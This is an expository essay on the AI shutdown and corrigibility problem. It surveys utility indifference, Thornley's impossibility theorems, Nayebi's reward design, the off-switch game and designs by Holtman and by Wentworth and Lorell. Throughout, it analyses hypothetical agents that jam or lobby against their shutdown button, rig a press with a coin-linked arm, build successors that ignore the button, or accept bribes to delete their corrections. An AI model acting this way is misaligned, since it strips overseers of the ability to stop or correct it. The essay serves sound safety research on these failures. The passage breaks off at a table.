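By Theorem 4, the agent compares these options by the normal utility it expects if nothing presses the button. If it watches, this expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected utility is 1 × 10 = 10, and the agent therefore builds the arm.

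The coin is just as likely to land tails as before, but now the arm presses the button when it does, and the agent receives compensation equal to what it would expect if the button were not pressed. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the compensation is 10. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* describes a casino version in which the compensation stays fixed at the original average. With the numbers here, an agent with fixed compensation would get 10 for heads and 5 for tails, or 7.5 on average, so it would already have a reason to press the button after bad news. The 2015 agent does even better because its plan also raises the compensation from 5 to 10.

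Soares and colleagues note that the agent might use the same trick to take wild gambles, having its button pressed in all but the best outcomes. If it bought a lottery ticket and arranged a press in case the ticket lost, it would value the ticket as a certain winner and pay far too much for it. An agent that can't reach its own button could commit to doing something destructive whenever it is disappointed, so that people press the button for it. This breaks the third requirement, that the agent have no incentive to cause a press. The second requirement, that it have no incentive to prevent one, also fails. If the programmers tend to shut the agent down just when it gets what its flawed normal goal counts as good news, the agent has a reason to change that tendency.

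Theorem 4 doesn't rule this out, because it covers only actions that change the chance of a press and lower the normal utility the agent expects without one. The arm raises that utility. When Soares and colleagues introduced their formula for a manipulative action, they warned that many such actions wouldn't fit it. An honest action might also fit it, such as spending time making a new program obedient, if that reassured the programmers. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent would avoid a class of bad actions and then found a bad action outside it, so it matters which actions a proof about the button covers.

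Armstrong and O'Rourke's concept of an "unriggable" event explains the failure. An event is unriggable if nothing the agent does can change its expected probability, and they prove that certain adjustments are safe for such events. A button press is riggable because an agent can build an arm to press the button. The random event on Armstrong's wire is meant to be unriggable, and if it is, the coin trick gains the agent nothing.

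An agent can still make bad bets when the event is unriggable. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent whose reward is the same constant whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet doesn't lower its reward. An agent with Armstrong's adjustment values each choice as if the wire always fails, so by the same reasoning it should be willing to stake everything on the wire failing. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that this version still makes agents act as if they had incorrect beliefs and take bad gambles.

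"Corrigibility" compared the coin trick to a criticism of evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them. The philosopher David Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news". An agent with the arm manages its news by arranging things so that an unpressed button means heads. The paper suggested that the agent should instead reason counterfactually, by asking what its actions would cause, and left the details to later work.

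That repair has proved difficult. Arbital's account of a proposal by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor starts with a simplified version. In it, the agent treats the chance of a press as fixed and looks for an action that actually produces that chance. In one example, an asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth. If the agent assumes a 10% chance of a press, its best plan seems to be to press the button if the asteroid hits, because that makes a hit look only 10% likely. But under that plan the true chance of a press is 99%. When the agent recalculates with that figure, the opposite plan looks best, so it never settles on a plan.

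In Olah and Taylor's actual proposal, the agent evaluates each case as if something outside the world had set the button, so it gains nothing by linking the button to the asteroid. Arbital reports a suspicion that such an agent would give almost no probability to the world it is in. *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* raises further difficulties, and its author was "quite unsure" whether a version of indifference without counterfactuals exists.

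### What the authors left open

Soares and colleagues thought the coin problem might be fixable but the successor problem would be harder, because it comes from the balancing itself. The successor problem also comes from the requirements. Before a press, an agent that strictly meets the fifth requirement acts exactly as a *U*ₙ-maximiser would, and a *U*ₙ-maximiser won't give up any *U*ₙ to make its successors obedient. So whatever adjustment the programmers choose, such an agent fails the fourth requirement whenever making its successors obedient would lower *U*ₙ. The programmers have to relax one of the two requirements.

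Relaxing the fifth means deciding how much of the normal goal the agent should give up to keep its shutdown behaviour intact. The programmers would have to state this amount in units of *U*ₙ, a function that they don't trust and may not understand. The main attraction of Armstrong's method had been that nobody needed to understand *U*ₙ. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest cancelling slightly less than all of the agent's reward under its new goal, so that the agent keeps a small interest in that goal and the correction is more stable. If the programmers did this with the button, the agent would care a little about how its shutdown went, but it would usually also care a little about whether the button was pressed. How small the uncancelled fraction must be for safety would again depend on how little the agent had to give up to interfere.

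The other open question is what "shut down" means. In the first version of the model, the programmers label some of the agent's last actions as shutdowns. That stops working once the agent can build successors, because the original machine might switch off while its program keeps running elsewhere. Whether the system has stopped then depends on what the agent did earlier, so *U*ₛ has to depend on the whole history.

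The construction agent has no obviously safe way to stop. If it lets go of the heavy machinery immediately, it may injure people nearby. If it first takes down any half-built structures, parts of it have to keep running for hours or days after the button is pressed, and it remains an active agent with a goal during that time. Soares and colleagues also worry that an agent told to dispose of dangerous materials before stopping might do so in a way nobody intended. Carey and Everitt (2023), whose requirements *Corrigibility Transformation* summarises, later added that a shutdown must not cause harm, but someone still has to specify what counts as harm on a building site.

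Theorems 3 to 6 hold for any shutdown function, including a badly chosen one, so researchers can work on the agent's incentives before settling on a definition of shutdown. Anybody building a real agent would need to solve both problems.

Soares and colleagues concluded that perhaps no simple combination of the two utility functions could meet all their requirements, and that a solution might require abandoning utility maximisation. They proved neither claim, as their theorems cover only one way of joining two functions and one way of balancing them. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) is one later attempt to do better within the same framework. Thornley has since proved three theorems suggesting that the problem also affects many agents outside this model.

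## How far do the impossibility results reach?

An impossibility result is a proof that no agent meeting certain assumptions can have a certain set of properties. Thornley's three theorems make it harder for a designer to avoid the 2015 theorems by building a different kind of agent. His first theorem doesn't involve a utility function. It assumes that the agent's preferences fit together in certain ways, and he states each of these assumptions as a separate condition that a designer could try to break.

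### Three theorems about preferences

The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave its button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose the agent puts the chance of a press at 10% if it leaves the button alone, 1% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. Thornley uses letters, and any numbers in that order will do. For now interference is free, so each option changes the chance of a press and nothing else. The theorem applies to agents that meet six conditions:

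1. The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges an action by what it predicts it will do or get next.
3. It doesn't care, in itself, whether it has tried to interfere with the button.
4. Moving probability between two things it likes equally makes no difference to it.
5. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
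6. It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A, with B otherwise, to a lower one.

Such an agent reliably tries to cause or prevent a button press, depending on whether it prefers the future with the press or without it.

The proof is easiest to follow with the coffee robot, which would rather stay on. By the third condition, if nobody presses the button, the robot is indifferent between having jammed it and having left it alone. The same holds if somebody does press it. The robot's three options therefore differ only in the probability that it stays on, which is 99%, 90% or 10%. By the sixth condition, it prefers the option with the highest probability. Because it thinks a step ahead, it knows that this option is jamming the button, so it jams the button. Thornley uses the remaining conditions to chain these comparisons together.

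A robot that only slightly prefers to stay on jams the button as reliably as one that strongly prefers to. But the theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference either way.

The Second Theorem shows how hard it is for an agent to have no preference about when it shuts down. It keeps the first and fifth conditions and adds completeness, which means that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. In Thornley's example, an agent discovers between zero and five facts for people and shuts down either early or late. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer, at least when the shutdown comes at the same time. Suppose it is indifferent between three facts with an early shutdown and three with a late one. It must then prefer four facts with a late shutdown to three with an early one, and three with an early shutdown to two with a late one. Each early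 outcome can therefore tie with at most one late outcome. Of the 36 possible pairs of an early and a late outcome, at most six are ties, and in the other 30 or more the agent has a preference about when it shuts down.

The 2015 model contained a special case of this. When interference carried no penalty, the only safe value for a shutdown was 10, because any other value broke the tie.

Thornley calls his example "unduly precise", since a useful agent only needs to prefer more facts by and large. He argues that the lesson carries over to agents with many such preferences, and concludes that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often try to interfere with the button. The proof doesn't establish "often", because the theorem counts pairs of outcomes, and how frequently a real agent would have to choose between the two outcomes in such a pair depends on its circumstances. Thornley is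 therefore right to say that the theorems "suggest" this conclusion.

### The price a patient agent will pay

In practice, interference takes time and effort, which might deter an agent. The Third Theorem concerns how much an agent would give up to interfere. Thornley again assumes completeness and the first and fifth conditions. He also assumes that a number can represent how far the agent achieves its goals at each step, and that the agent doesn't distinguish between histories with the same numbers and the same moment of shutdown.

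The further assumption is patience, a willingness to accept less now for more later. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover nothing now and 101 facts at the next step than 50 facts now and nothing at the next step. Thornley regards this as a low standard of usefulness. Suppose also that it is indifferent between shutting down at once and idling for one step before shutting down. It must then prefer nothing now and 101 facts later to 50 facts now followed immediately by shutdown, so it will give up 50 facts to stop somebody pressing the button.

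In general, for every trade between an earlier and a later step that a patient agent would accept, it would also accept a sacrifice either to prevent a shutdown or to cause one. The more patient the agent, the larger the sacrifice it would accept. Suppose the fact-finder values a fact found at the next step at a fixed fraction of a fact found now. If the fraction is 0.9, it will give up as many as 90 facts now to avoid being off for the step in which it could find 101. If the fraction is 0.4, it will give up as many as 40. Making the agent less patient shrinks the sacrifice but doesn't eliminate it, and at 0.4 the agent already fails Thornley's test of usefulness, because it would take 50 facts now over 101 at the next step.

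Thornley still thinks impatient agents are a promising idea. A developer could reward an agent less for results that arrive later, and the agent would be safe if interfering always meant giving up more than it was willing to. The developer would have to know that this held in every situation the agent might meet, including ones where interfering meant giving up very little.

### Which condition to give up

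Thornley wants the theorems to work as a checklist. Anyone who is confident that an agent won't interfere with its button must be at least as confident that it breaks one of the conditions. He therefore considers, for each condition, whether a developer could train a useful agent to break it and whether breaking it would help keep the agent under control.

| Condition to give up | Thornley's assessment |
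|---|---|
| Thinking a step ahead | The agent would probably be useless |
| Preferring better chances of better things | The agent could hardly act sensibly under uncertainty |
| Consistent chains of preference; indifference to moving probability between equals | Perhaps trainable, but hard to see how it would help |
| Not caring about interference in itself | The natural candidate, but nobody could tell whether the aversion was general and strong enough |
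| Preferences that ignore what else is on offer | Some promise; Armstrong's utility indifference belongs here, with the faults found in 2015 |
| Patience | Promising, but every reduction costs usefulness |
| Completeness | Under investigation in his later work |

Utility indifference belongs in the fifth row because it compensates the agent for a shutdown according to what the agent could otherwise have achieved. If the agent's best alternative is worth 10, it values a shutdown at 10 and ranks it above another outcome worth 5. If its best alternative is worth 3, it ranks the shutdown below that same outcome. Its preference between the shutdown and the other outcome therefore depends on what other options it has.

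No row gets a clear yes on both counts, although Thornley describes his survey as cursory. Breaking a condition is also only a minimum requirement, because it removes one proof that the agent will interfere with the button without showing that the agent will leave it alone.

### An agent that can rewrite its rewards

Nayebi reaches an impossibility result from a different starting point. His agent receives a numerical reward at each step and acts to maximize the total, with later rewards counting for less. It may see only part of its surroundings. His proposition is that no single reward function can meet all five requirements in the class of environments with three features: an "off" action that brings zero reward forever, a "rewire" action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as anything the agent could otherwise earn, and states that are catastrophic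 for people but give the agent a positive reward.

The argument depends mostly on the rewire action, which guarantees the largest possible reward at every later step. An agent that wants the largest total will take this action and then have no reason to do its job. The argument is sound, but its conclusion is close to its assumptions, since the environment offers an action that yields more reward whatever reward function the designer picks. The argument also requires the agent to count the rewired numbers as reward. The coffee robot judges each future by its present utility function, so a future with a high number on a counter and no coffee on the desk scores zero, and the robot would not take the rewire action.

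The proof establishes less about shutdown. Nayebi fixes the reward for being off at zero, which excludes any design that compensates the agent for shutting down. Switching off is also the agent's own action, and the set-up contains no operator who requests it. The proof therefore shows that an agent expecting positive reward won't switch itself off, which is what the third requirement calls for when nobody has told the agent to stop. Nayebi describes the proposition as a generalisation of the shutdown results of Soares and colleagues, but it leaves out their central difficulty, how much a shutdown should be worth. His last step is also flawed. He argues that the agent would go through a catastrophic state to reach a reward half the size of the one it gets from rewiring, although rewiring is still available. The proposition holds without this step.

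Nayebi gets around the result by giving the agent five rewards instead of one. In order of priority, they reward deferring to the person in charge, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding side effects that are hard to undo, and doing the task. He sets the weights so far apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer or be honest.

Nayebi's first theorem about this design covers a single-round game in which the agent can act at once (which disables the switch), wait for the person's decision, or turn itself off. He proves that the best policy is always to wait and to send only true messages, however little the person knows and however badly she decides. This is because the agent earns its reward for waiting whatever she does next. He also shows that this guarantees little about results. If acting is worth −2, being off is worth −1, and the person approves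 everything, an agent that defers perfectly takes the more harmful option every time.

Soares and colleagues worried that an agent would search for deceptions outside the definition. This game removes that worry because its three moves and fixed list of true and false sentences leave little to search through. Nayebi accepts that in a real system the rewards would have to be learned, and that the remaining risk depends on how well they match the intended ones.

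Separate rewards probably also do not explain why the design escapes his own impossibility result. The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five rewards, which is a single number. If the game included an action that replaced this number with a much larger constant, the agent would have the same reason to take it as any other reward maximiser. The design escapes the result because no such action is available. The single-round game does not include one, and the proof for longer games rules it out by assuming that the reward at each step never exceeds a fixed maximum.

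The theorem for longer games also requires the agent to value future rewards so little that it can't gain by misbehaving now for the sake of later steps. In Nayebi's appendix, the next step's reward must count for less than a third of the present one. To such an agent, 101 facts at the next step would be worth fewer than 34 facts now, so it fails Thornley's test of usefulness by a wide margin. Nayebi's alternative for more patient agents is to cap the rewards, but a cap on every step doesn't obviously help, because it also shrinks the penalty for misbehaving now.

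The guarantee weakens quickly when the agent's learned rewards or its planning are slightly off. The theorem multiplies these errors by a factor that grows with the number of rounds. If each step counts for a third of the one before, the factor is almost 30,000 after ten rounds, so the theorem meaningfully limits the chance of failure only if the errors are tiny. According to the abstract, people also get a net benefit, but with any error at all, this part of the theorem guarantees something only if the lowest expected task value on any safe step exceeds the highest possible value, which can't happen.

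Nayebi meets the fourth requirement by stipulation, defining the action of creating a new agent so that the new agent inherits all five rewards. The problem in the 2015 model was that the agent had a reason not to build its successors this way. Engineers would solve that problem if they could force every successor to inherit the rewards, but the theorem only assumes that they can.

Nayebi also proves that, when agents may have been tampered with, no program can decide for every agent in every environment whether the agent will ever violate the requirements. The proof uses the halting problem, the known result that no program can tell whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop. For any program, there could be an agent that runs it and misbehaves exactly when the program stops. A perfect checker of agents could therefore tell whether any program stops, which is impossible. This rules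 out a universal test, but a designer needs to check only one agent and can choose one that is easy to check. Nayebi also shows that testing over a limited number of steps is feasible.

### What a shutdown request changes

The theorems about preferences need different scrutiny, because their proofs are sound. Thorstad accepts Thornley's First Theorem but argues that it describes an agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to do anything, whereas the worrying case is an agent that continues after people have told it to stop. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it prefers eating the thing to dropping it, but once he tells the dog to drop it, the dog prefers dropping it.

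Thorstad adds a step at the beginning in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. The request can change two things.

The results' implications depend first on what the agent believes. Suppose a robot carrying coffee values the delivery at 1 and thinks there is a 0.1% chance that something it can't see will turn the trip into a disaster worth −100. Carrying on has an expected value of 0.999 − 0.1 = 0.899, so the robot would rather stay on. Then its owner shouts at it to stop. If people rarely do this without a reason, the robot might raise its estimate of that chance to 5%. Carrying on is now worth 0.95 − 5 = −4.05, so the robot would rather be off. The First Theorem still applies, but it now implies that the robot will try to get its button pressed.

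The second is what the agent cares about. An agent that respects people's wishes will distinguish between ignoring an order and interfering with a button when nobody has given an order. Such an agent doesn't meet Thornley's third condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

These escapes are quite different, because the first depends on the robot sharing its owner's view of what a disaster is. Operators want a button partly in case the agent's goals are wrong. A robot that scores the disaster as harmless learns from the shout only that somebody is about to press the button. Thorstad replies that failing to do everything people want is a long way from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, and compares this to his dog, which sometimes disobeys him but will not eat him. This is a fair point about extreme cases, and it puts the burden of proof on those who predict them. But it is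 less reassuring to a developer who doesn't know what goals an agent has acquired.

The second escape doesn't cover what the agent does before the request arrives. A dog that drops things when told to, but would rather eat them, has a reason to stay out of earshot. Likewise, an agent that obeys orders only once it has received them may do better by preventing people from giving them, and Thorstad's own version of the problem requires that it not do this. Respect for people's wishes rules out this behavior only if it extends to wishes they haven't yet had the chance to express.

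Thorstad and Thornley also have different aims. Thorstad asks whether the theorem alone shows that an agent heading for catastrophe would be hard to stop, and it doesn't. Thornley wants a design that developers can be sure of. An agent that will probably defer because it probably cares what people want would strongly support Thorstad's argument but would not satisfy Thornley.

### The off-switch game and its limits

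Thorstad's point about beliefs is the idea behind the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a robot is unsure what its owner wants. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates this with a person who writes down her goal, locks it in a safe deposit box and tells the AI to pursue whatever the paper says. If the AI makes paperclips because it guesses that they are the goal, it stops when she tells it that the guess is wrong.

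Let *U* be the value to the owner of the action the robot is considering. The robot gets *U* if it acts straight away and 0 if it switches itself off. If it waits, a fully rational owner lets it act when *U* is positive and switches it off when *U* is negative, so the robot gets whichever is larger, *U* or 0. On average, waiting is therefore never worse than acting at once or switching off. It beats the better of those two moves by the smaller of two amounts, the value the robot expects from the cases where the action is good and the harm it expects from the cases where it is bad. If either amount is zero, the robot is already sure what to do and gains nothing by leaving the decision to the owner.

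The table shows how this advantage shrinks as the robot grows more confident, assuming coffee is worth 1 when the owner wants it and −1 when she doesn't. The last column gives the owner's error rate above which the robot does better to ignore her.

| Robot's confidence that she wants coffee | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect owner | Highest error rate it will tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
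| 60% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | none |

In this example, the robot defers as long as its owner is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. That is sensible if the robot's confidence is justified. If the robot is 99% confident for bad reasons, it will still override an owner who is wrong once in fifty decisions.

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* gives scenarios in which a robot loses its incentive to follow shutdown commands because its programmers made an error in specifying the range of possible human goals. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), a machine infers from people's behaviour what they want. In a simple case, the programmers overlook the possibility that the robot's owner doesn't want coffee. The robot is unsure whether she wants it a little or a lot, but is certain that she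 wants it. When she reaches for the off switch, the robot can only conclude that she is making a mistake, so it has no reason to stop. Carey concludes that researchers should look for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small verified module, instead of relying on everything the agent believes about human goals.

Giving the two players different information also changes the result. Suppose a robot assistant can see a leak under the sink, its owner can't, and the assistant has no way to tell her. If it waits for permission to turn off the water, she will refuse, so it acts without asking. Nayebi reports that Garber and colleagues found a stranger effect in a version of the game where each player sees only part of the situation. Giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant less inclined to wait, because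 the person learns something from the assistant's choice to wait. Nayebi's own design avoids the problem by rewarding the assistant for waiting, whatever it believes.

Thorstad also cites the philosopher Sven Neth's 2025 paper *Off-switching not guaranteed*, which challenges the result. The proof that waiting is never worse relies on the fact that expected-utility maximisers never lose, by their own estimate, from free information that they can choose how to use. Agents that weigh risks in other ways can prefer not to know. The proof also treats the owner's decision as a true report of what she wants. If the robot thinks that her decision may reflect a passing mood or someone else's pressure, waiting may no longer be the better choice. The reassuring result therefore depends on assumptions about rationality as much as the alarming results do.

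A related way around the impossibility results doesn't require the agent to doubt its goal. *The Veto Variable* assumes an agent that is sure of both its goal and its competence in pursuing it. An agent that is sure of its goal but suspects that it makes mistakes has a reason to keep its overseers if they tend to catch those mistakes. It would value them for helping it achieve the goal it already has, so this protects people much better against a clumsy agent than against one with the wrong goal.

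### Has expected utility carried too much weight?

Because the results depend so much on the assumptions, the choice of assumptions needs a defence. Raemon (2025), who worked on the website for MIRI's book, reposted parts of MIRI's case on the forum LessWrong in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*. He explains that an earlier draft attributed MIRI's unusually strong confidence to technical intuitions its researchers formed while working on corrigibility. In the extracts, MIRI also argues that openness to correction conflicts with planning, because solving hard problems means finding unexpected ways round obstacles, and an agent good at that will also find ways round its programmers' safeguards.

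Critics on the forum object that the original work assumes a specific kind of rational agent, one that maximises expected utility over certain kinds of outcomes, and that MIRI has treated a conflict between this model and corrigibility as though it settled the matter. One compares it to older results in learning theory, which seemed to imply that large neural networks would overfit and never work well. On this view, a mature field would have some twenty papers on different settings, each weakening the assumptions and mapping ways to evade the theorems. Defenders reply that expected utility is the best available theory of rational agency and has made good predictions in economics. The critics answer that even the best available theory may be a poor guide to how trained neural networks behave.

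The usual argument for expected utility is that agents without it can lose money for nothing. A person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the drink she started with, three pennies poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. Some critics say an AI doesn't need to be immune to every such trick, so developers can aim for one that isn't. The response is that a very capable agent might notice the losses and change itself to prevent them. Whether it would is partly an empirical question. An agent would modify itself according to its current preferences, and those might include a preference for staying as it is.

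Thorstad notes, without pressing the point himself, that philosophers have also disputed whether rationality requires several of Thornley's conditions, including consistent chains of preference, thinking backwards from the next step, and ignoring what else is on offer. These challenges bear less on machines than they seem to, because training could lead an agent to satisfy a condition that rationality doesn't require, by rewarding behaviour that fits it.

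The best reply to the critics is that similar problems arise under weaker assumptions. Thornley's First Theorem doesn't require completeness, and it uses only parts of the independence axiom, the rule about mixing prospects that underlies expected-utility theory. *The Veto Variable* describes a 2022 result by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli about "retargetable" decision-makers, systems that people could give many different objectives by changing a setting. Across those objectives, such systems tend to keep more options open, and a shutdown closes options. The result covers many kinds of decision rule, but it concerns a tendency across possible objectives, so it doesn't predict what any particular agent will do.

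Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) weaken the assumptions in another direction, by considering an agent that has learned its goal in training. As Thorstad explains their argument, training determines what the agent values in the situations it has met, but not what it values elsewhere. Suppose that in a new situation the agent can either shut down or move to a state that it can keep returning to. For any learned goal that makes shutting down best, swapping the values of shutdown and the other state gives another goal that fits the training equally well and, if the agent is patient enough, makes shutting down a mistake. If all goals that fit the training are equally likely, at most half of them make shutting down best. With nine such states instead of one, at most a tenth do.

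Thorstad rejects the assumption that these goals are equally likely. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake merely because it has never seen one. Likewise, a system that has learned to obey shutdown requests in some situations will probably obey them in similar ones. His objection to the assumption succeeds, and without that assumption the swap shows only that the unwelcome goals are compatible with training, not that they are likely.

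Other work with general assumptions reaches milder conclusions. In *The Veto Variable*, Aaron Kingsley Clark reports that the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow studied agents with randomly chosen basic desires. Gallow found a bias towards preserving those desires and keeping options open, but concluded that we shouldn't think such an agent more likely than not to make choices that promote its own survival. Clark replies that a shutdown plainly frustrates any goal that takes time to achieve, whatever the odds for randomly chosen goals. He accepts that this shows the direction of an incentive, not its size.

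Impossibility results are easy to overstate, as an exchange about one forum post shows. *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent* examines agents that let people redirect them towards any course of action. ("VNM" stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern, who gave expected utility its standard axioms.) It concludes that no such agent can be an expected-utility maximiser, unless it is indifferent between all outcomes and is required only to tolerate redirection. A reader suggested a stronger title, to the effect that corrigibility is never compatible with the axioms in any decision problem of this type. The author declined because he had shown this for only one such problem.

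Clark also lists the assumptions, including completeness, that let him describe an agent's situation with a single number, and he states that his argument doesn't apply to agents with incomplete preferences. He notes that Thornley's proposal for agents that accept shutdown works by rejecting the completeness assumption, not by disputing the conclusion.

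## What designs have come out of the five requirements?

The five requirements were meant to show exactly where a design fails, so that the next one could do better. If they do, later designs should meet more of them than the 2015 agents did, or meet them under weaker assumptions. People who disagree about a design should also be able to settle it by working through a case.

Koen Holtman's design keeps expected-utility maximisation and repairs utility indifference. John Wentworth and David Lorell's design divides the agent into two parts that have to agree. Thornley's design gives up completeness, one of the conditions on his own checklist.

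### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman quotes the five requirements and says his agent satisfies all of them. The agent runs a car factory for 25 steps and can build ten petrol or ten electric cars in each. A petrol car is worth 2 points until people press a button and −2 afterwards, while an electric car is always worth 1. Pressing the button leaves the agent running but changes its goal, so the model covers goal updates as well as shutdown.

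Without lobbying, the people press the button at the end of the sixth step. The agent can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the remaining resources to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman simulated an agent with perfect foresight, which is easy in a world this small, and varied how far one round of lobbying moved the press. Without any correction, the agent obeyed the button but lobbied to delay it. When one round could delay the press by a step and a half or more, the people never pressed the button.

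Holtman then added a one-time reward that the agent receives when the button is pressed. It equals the reward the agent would have received by pursuing its normal goal from then on, minus the reward it can now expect under the new goal. With this addition, the agent did not lobby at any of the strengths he reports.

The payment resembles the 2015 adjustment, which Holtman also ran in his simulator. That adjustment depends on what the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button. An agent with perfect foresight often knows that somebody will, so the condition has probability zero and the formula is undefined. When Holtman set the undefined value to zero, the agent lobbied. He then dropped the condition, and the agent still lobbied for an earlier press when lobbying was powerful. The formula replayed the last step before the press, in which nine petrol cars counted as 18 points under the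 old goal and −18 under the new one. The difference gave the agent a bonus of 36 points, which it tried to get as early as possible. Holtman's own payment starts from the state of the factory at the press, so it doesn't replay that step.

It also mostly prevents the coin trick. Holtman let the agent take a gamble that doubles one step's production if it wins and loses all of it otherwise, with a little arm that presses the button after a loss. The 2015 agent took the gamble even at a 30% chance of winning. Holtman's agent takes it only when the chance of winning is at least 50%. But the arm takes no resources to build and comes with the gamble, so the agent builds it whenever the gamble is good, which breaks the third requirement. Holtman's solution is to make the arm use up resources and to let the agent gamble without one.

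He relies on the same answer for direct interference. In one simulation, the agent could press or disable the button, with a small side effect on that step's output. It left the button alone when interfering lowered output by 1%, but interfered when doing so raised output by 1%. Holtman therefore wants engineers to make tampering take a lot of resources. For example, a control centre could regularly send the agent a signed message permitting it to continue, and people would "press the button" by telling the centre to stop sending it. To defeat this, the agent would have to break the encryption or attack the centre. This is sensible engineering, but Soares and colleagues wanted the utility function itself to leave the agent with no reason to interfere. Holtman's agent has no reason to interfere only as long as doing so never helps it make cars.

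### Keeping successors obedient

The 2015 agent's worst failure was writing software that ignored the button. Holtman blames this partly on the 2015 model, which put the utility function outside the world, where nothing could change it and the agent had no reason to protect it. He puts the function inside the world, where the agent can rewrite it and others can corrupt it. The agent judges any rewrite by its current function.

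Suppose that carrying on with the normal goal is worth 10 and that obeying the button properly is worth 3 under the shutdown function. After a press, an obedient agent gets 3 plus a payment of 10 − 3 = 7, for a total of 10. If the agent had rewritten itself to ignore the button, and its behaviour after the press were worth 0, it would still get the payment of 7, because Holtman calculates the payment from what an obedient agent could have achieved from that point. Its total would be 7, so the rewrite would lose it 3 points. Holtman proves that the agent has an incentive to avoid any rewrite that would change its behaviour after a press, provided there is some chance of a press.

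The argument applies only to the agent's own function, not to other machines. If the agent has built a second production line that nobody can stop, even an obedient agent starting from that point would get a low shutdown score. The compensating term rises by as much as that score falls, so the agent loses nothing by building the line, as in 2015. In Holtman's simulation, the agent had no preference between a line that stops on a signal and one that never stops when both cost the same. If the second had been slightly cheaper, the agent would have built it.

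Holtman's remedy is a floor that takes 10,000 points from the agent in any step from which an obedient agent could expect to earn less than 5 under the shutdown function. With the floor, the agent builds the line that stops. Unlike the agent without a floor, it also gives up one car to prevent a breakdown that would later make it unable to build electric cars. Holtman adds this as a sixth requirement, that the agent keep in working order whatever it will need for a minimally successful shutdown.

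With the floor, Holtman answers a question left open in 2015: how much of the normal goal an agent should give up to keep its shutdown behaviour intact. His agent gives up as much as it needs to stay above the floor and no more, though somebody still has to choose the floor's value. He also tried cancelling only nine-tenths of the difference between the two goals. That agent still built the line that stops, but it also did a small amount of lobbying.

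The floor protects only what the shutdown function measures. Holtman's example is a production line that builds petrol engines but no cars. His shutdown function counts finished cars, so the agent has no incentive to make the engine line stoppable. He expects capable agents to want machines they can redirect, because their own subgoals may change, and he assumes this will be enough to satisfy the fourth requirement. The assumption is plausible for an agent unsure of its future plans, but it is weaker than the proof he gives for the agent's own function.

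### What Holtman's agent costs

Holtman's agent invests as though nobody will ever press the button. In one run, just before someone presses the button, it stops production to upgrade the petrol line, and it never uses the upgrade. Holtman accepts this waste for the sake of safety.

An intruder can also bribe the agent to delete its own correction. In Holtman's simulation, six free petrol cars were enough. A fixed penalty of 10,000 for changing its function raised the number of cars needed to about 5,006. But with a very large penalty, the agent might devote a lot of resources to protecting its function from meteorites, and anyone could extort cars from it by threatening to tamper with the function, even if the threat was not very credible. Holtman concludes that no design can be corrigible in every possible world.

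Holtman found his most interesting failure while writing the proof. He could finish it only by assuming that the rest of the world behaves identically whichever function the agent is running. If the agent could make that assumption false, he found, it would build a device to detect a purely obedient agent and sabotage that agent's electric cars. The device never goes off, because the real agent runs the full function. But it lowers the score that the formula subtracts, which raises the compensating term, and the agent then lobbies for an early press. Arbital's warning about putting a minus sign in front of a utility function applies here. Holtman repaired the fault in a second version, which needs fewer assumptions. The discovery is good evidence for working with proofs, because simulations of the factory alone would probably not have suggested such a device.

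He also reports that his later work describes an agent that provably meets all six requirements but may still do some lobbying "for other reasons", meaning it may try to influence the people who hold the button.

### Two subagents and a veto

Wentworth and Lorell (2024) say in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* that they are not yet trying to solve the whole shutdown problem, only to get past the barriers that MIRI found. Their agent should obey the button, not want to manipulate it, and build only successors with both properties.

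The agent contains two decision-makers, called subagents. One maximises the normal utility function and the other maximises the shutdown function. The agent takes an action only if both agree to it. Otherwise, it takes a default action that its designers chose in advance, such as doing nothing.

The first subagent also plans as though something outside the world will leave the button unpressed, and the second as though something outside the world will press it. In causal modelling, this is an intervention, which sets a variable directly and cuts it off from its usual causes. Olah and Taylor's proposal used a similar device. Since neither subagent thinks that anything in the world affects the button, neither has a reason to try to influence it. The coin trick should therefore fail, because both would expect an arm wired to the button to be useless.

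Wentworth and Lorell add bargaining between the subagents. Each subagent is sure that the button will be in the state it expects, so each agrees to hand over control if it is wrong. Once the button's state is known, the subagent that was right controls the whole agent. If the button was pressed, that is the subagent that wants to shut down.

The veto deals with successors. Take the construction agent again, with invented scores for doing nothing:

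| | Normal utility if unpressed | Shutdown utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (the default) | 0 | −10 |
| Software that obeys the button | 9.99 | 0 |
| Software that ignores the button | 10 | −1,000,000 |

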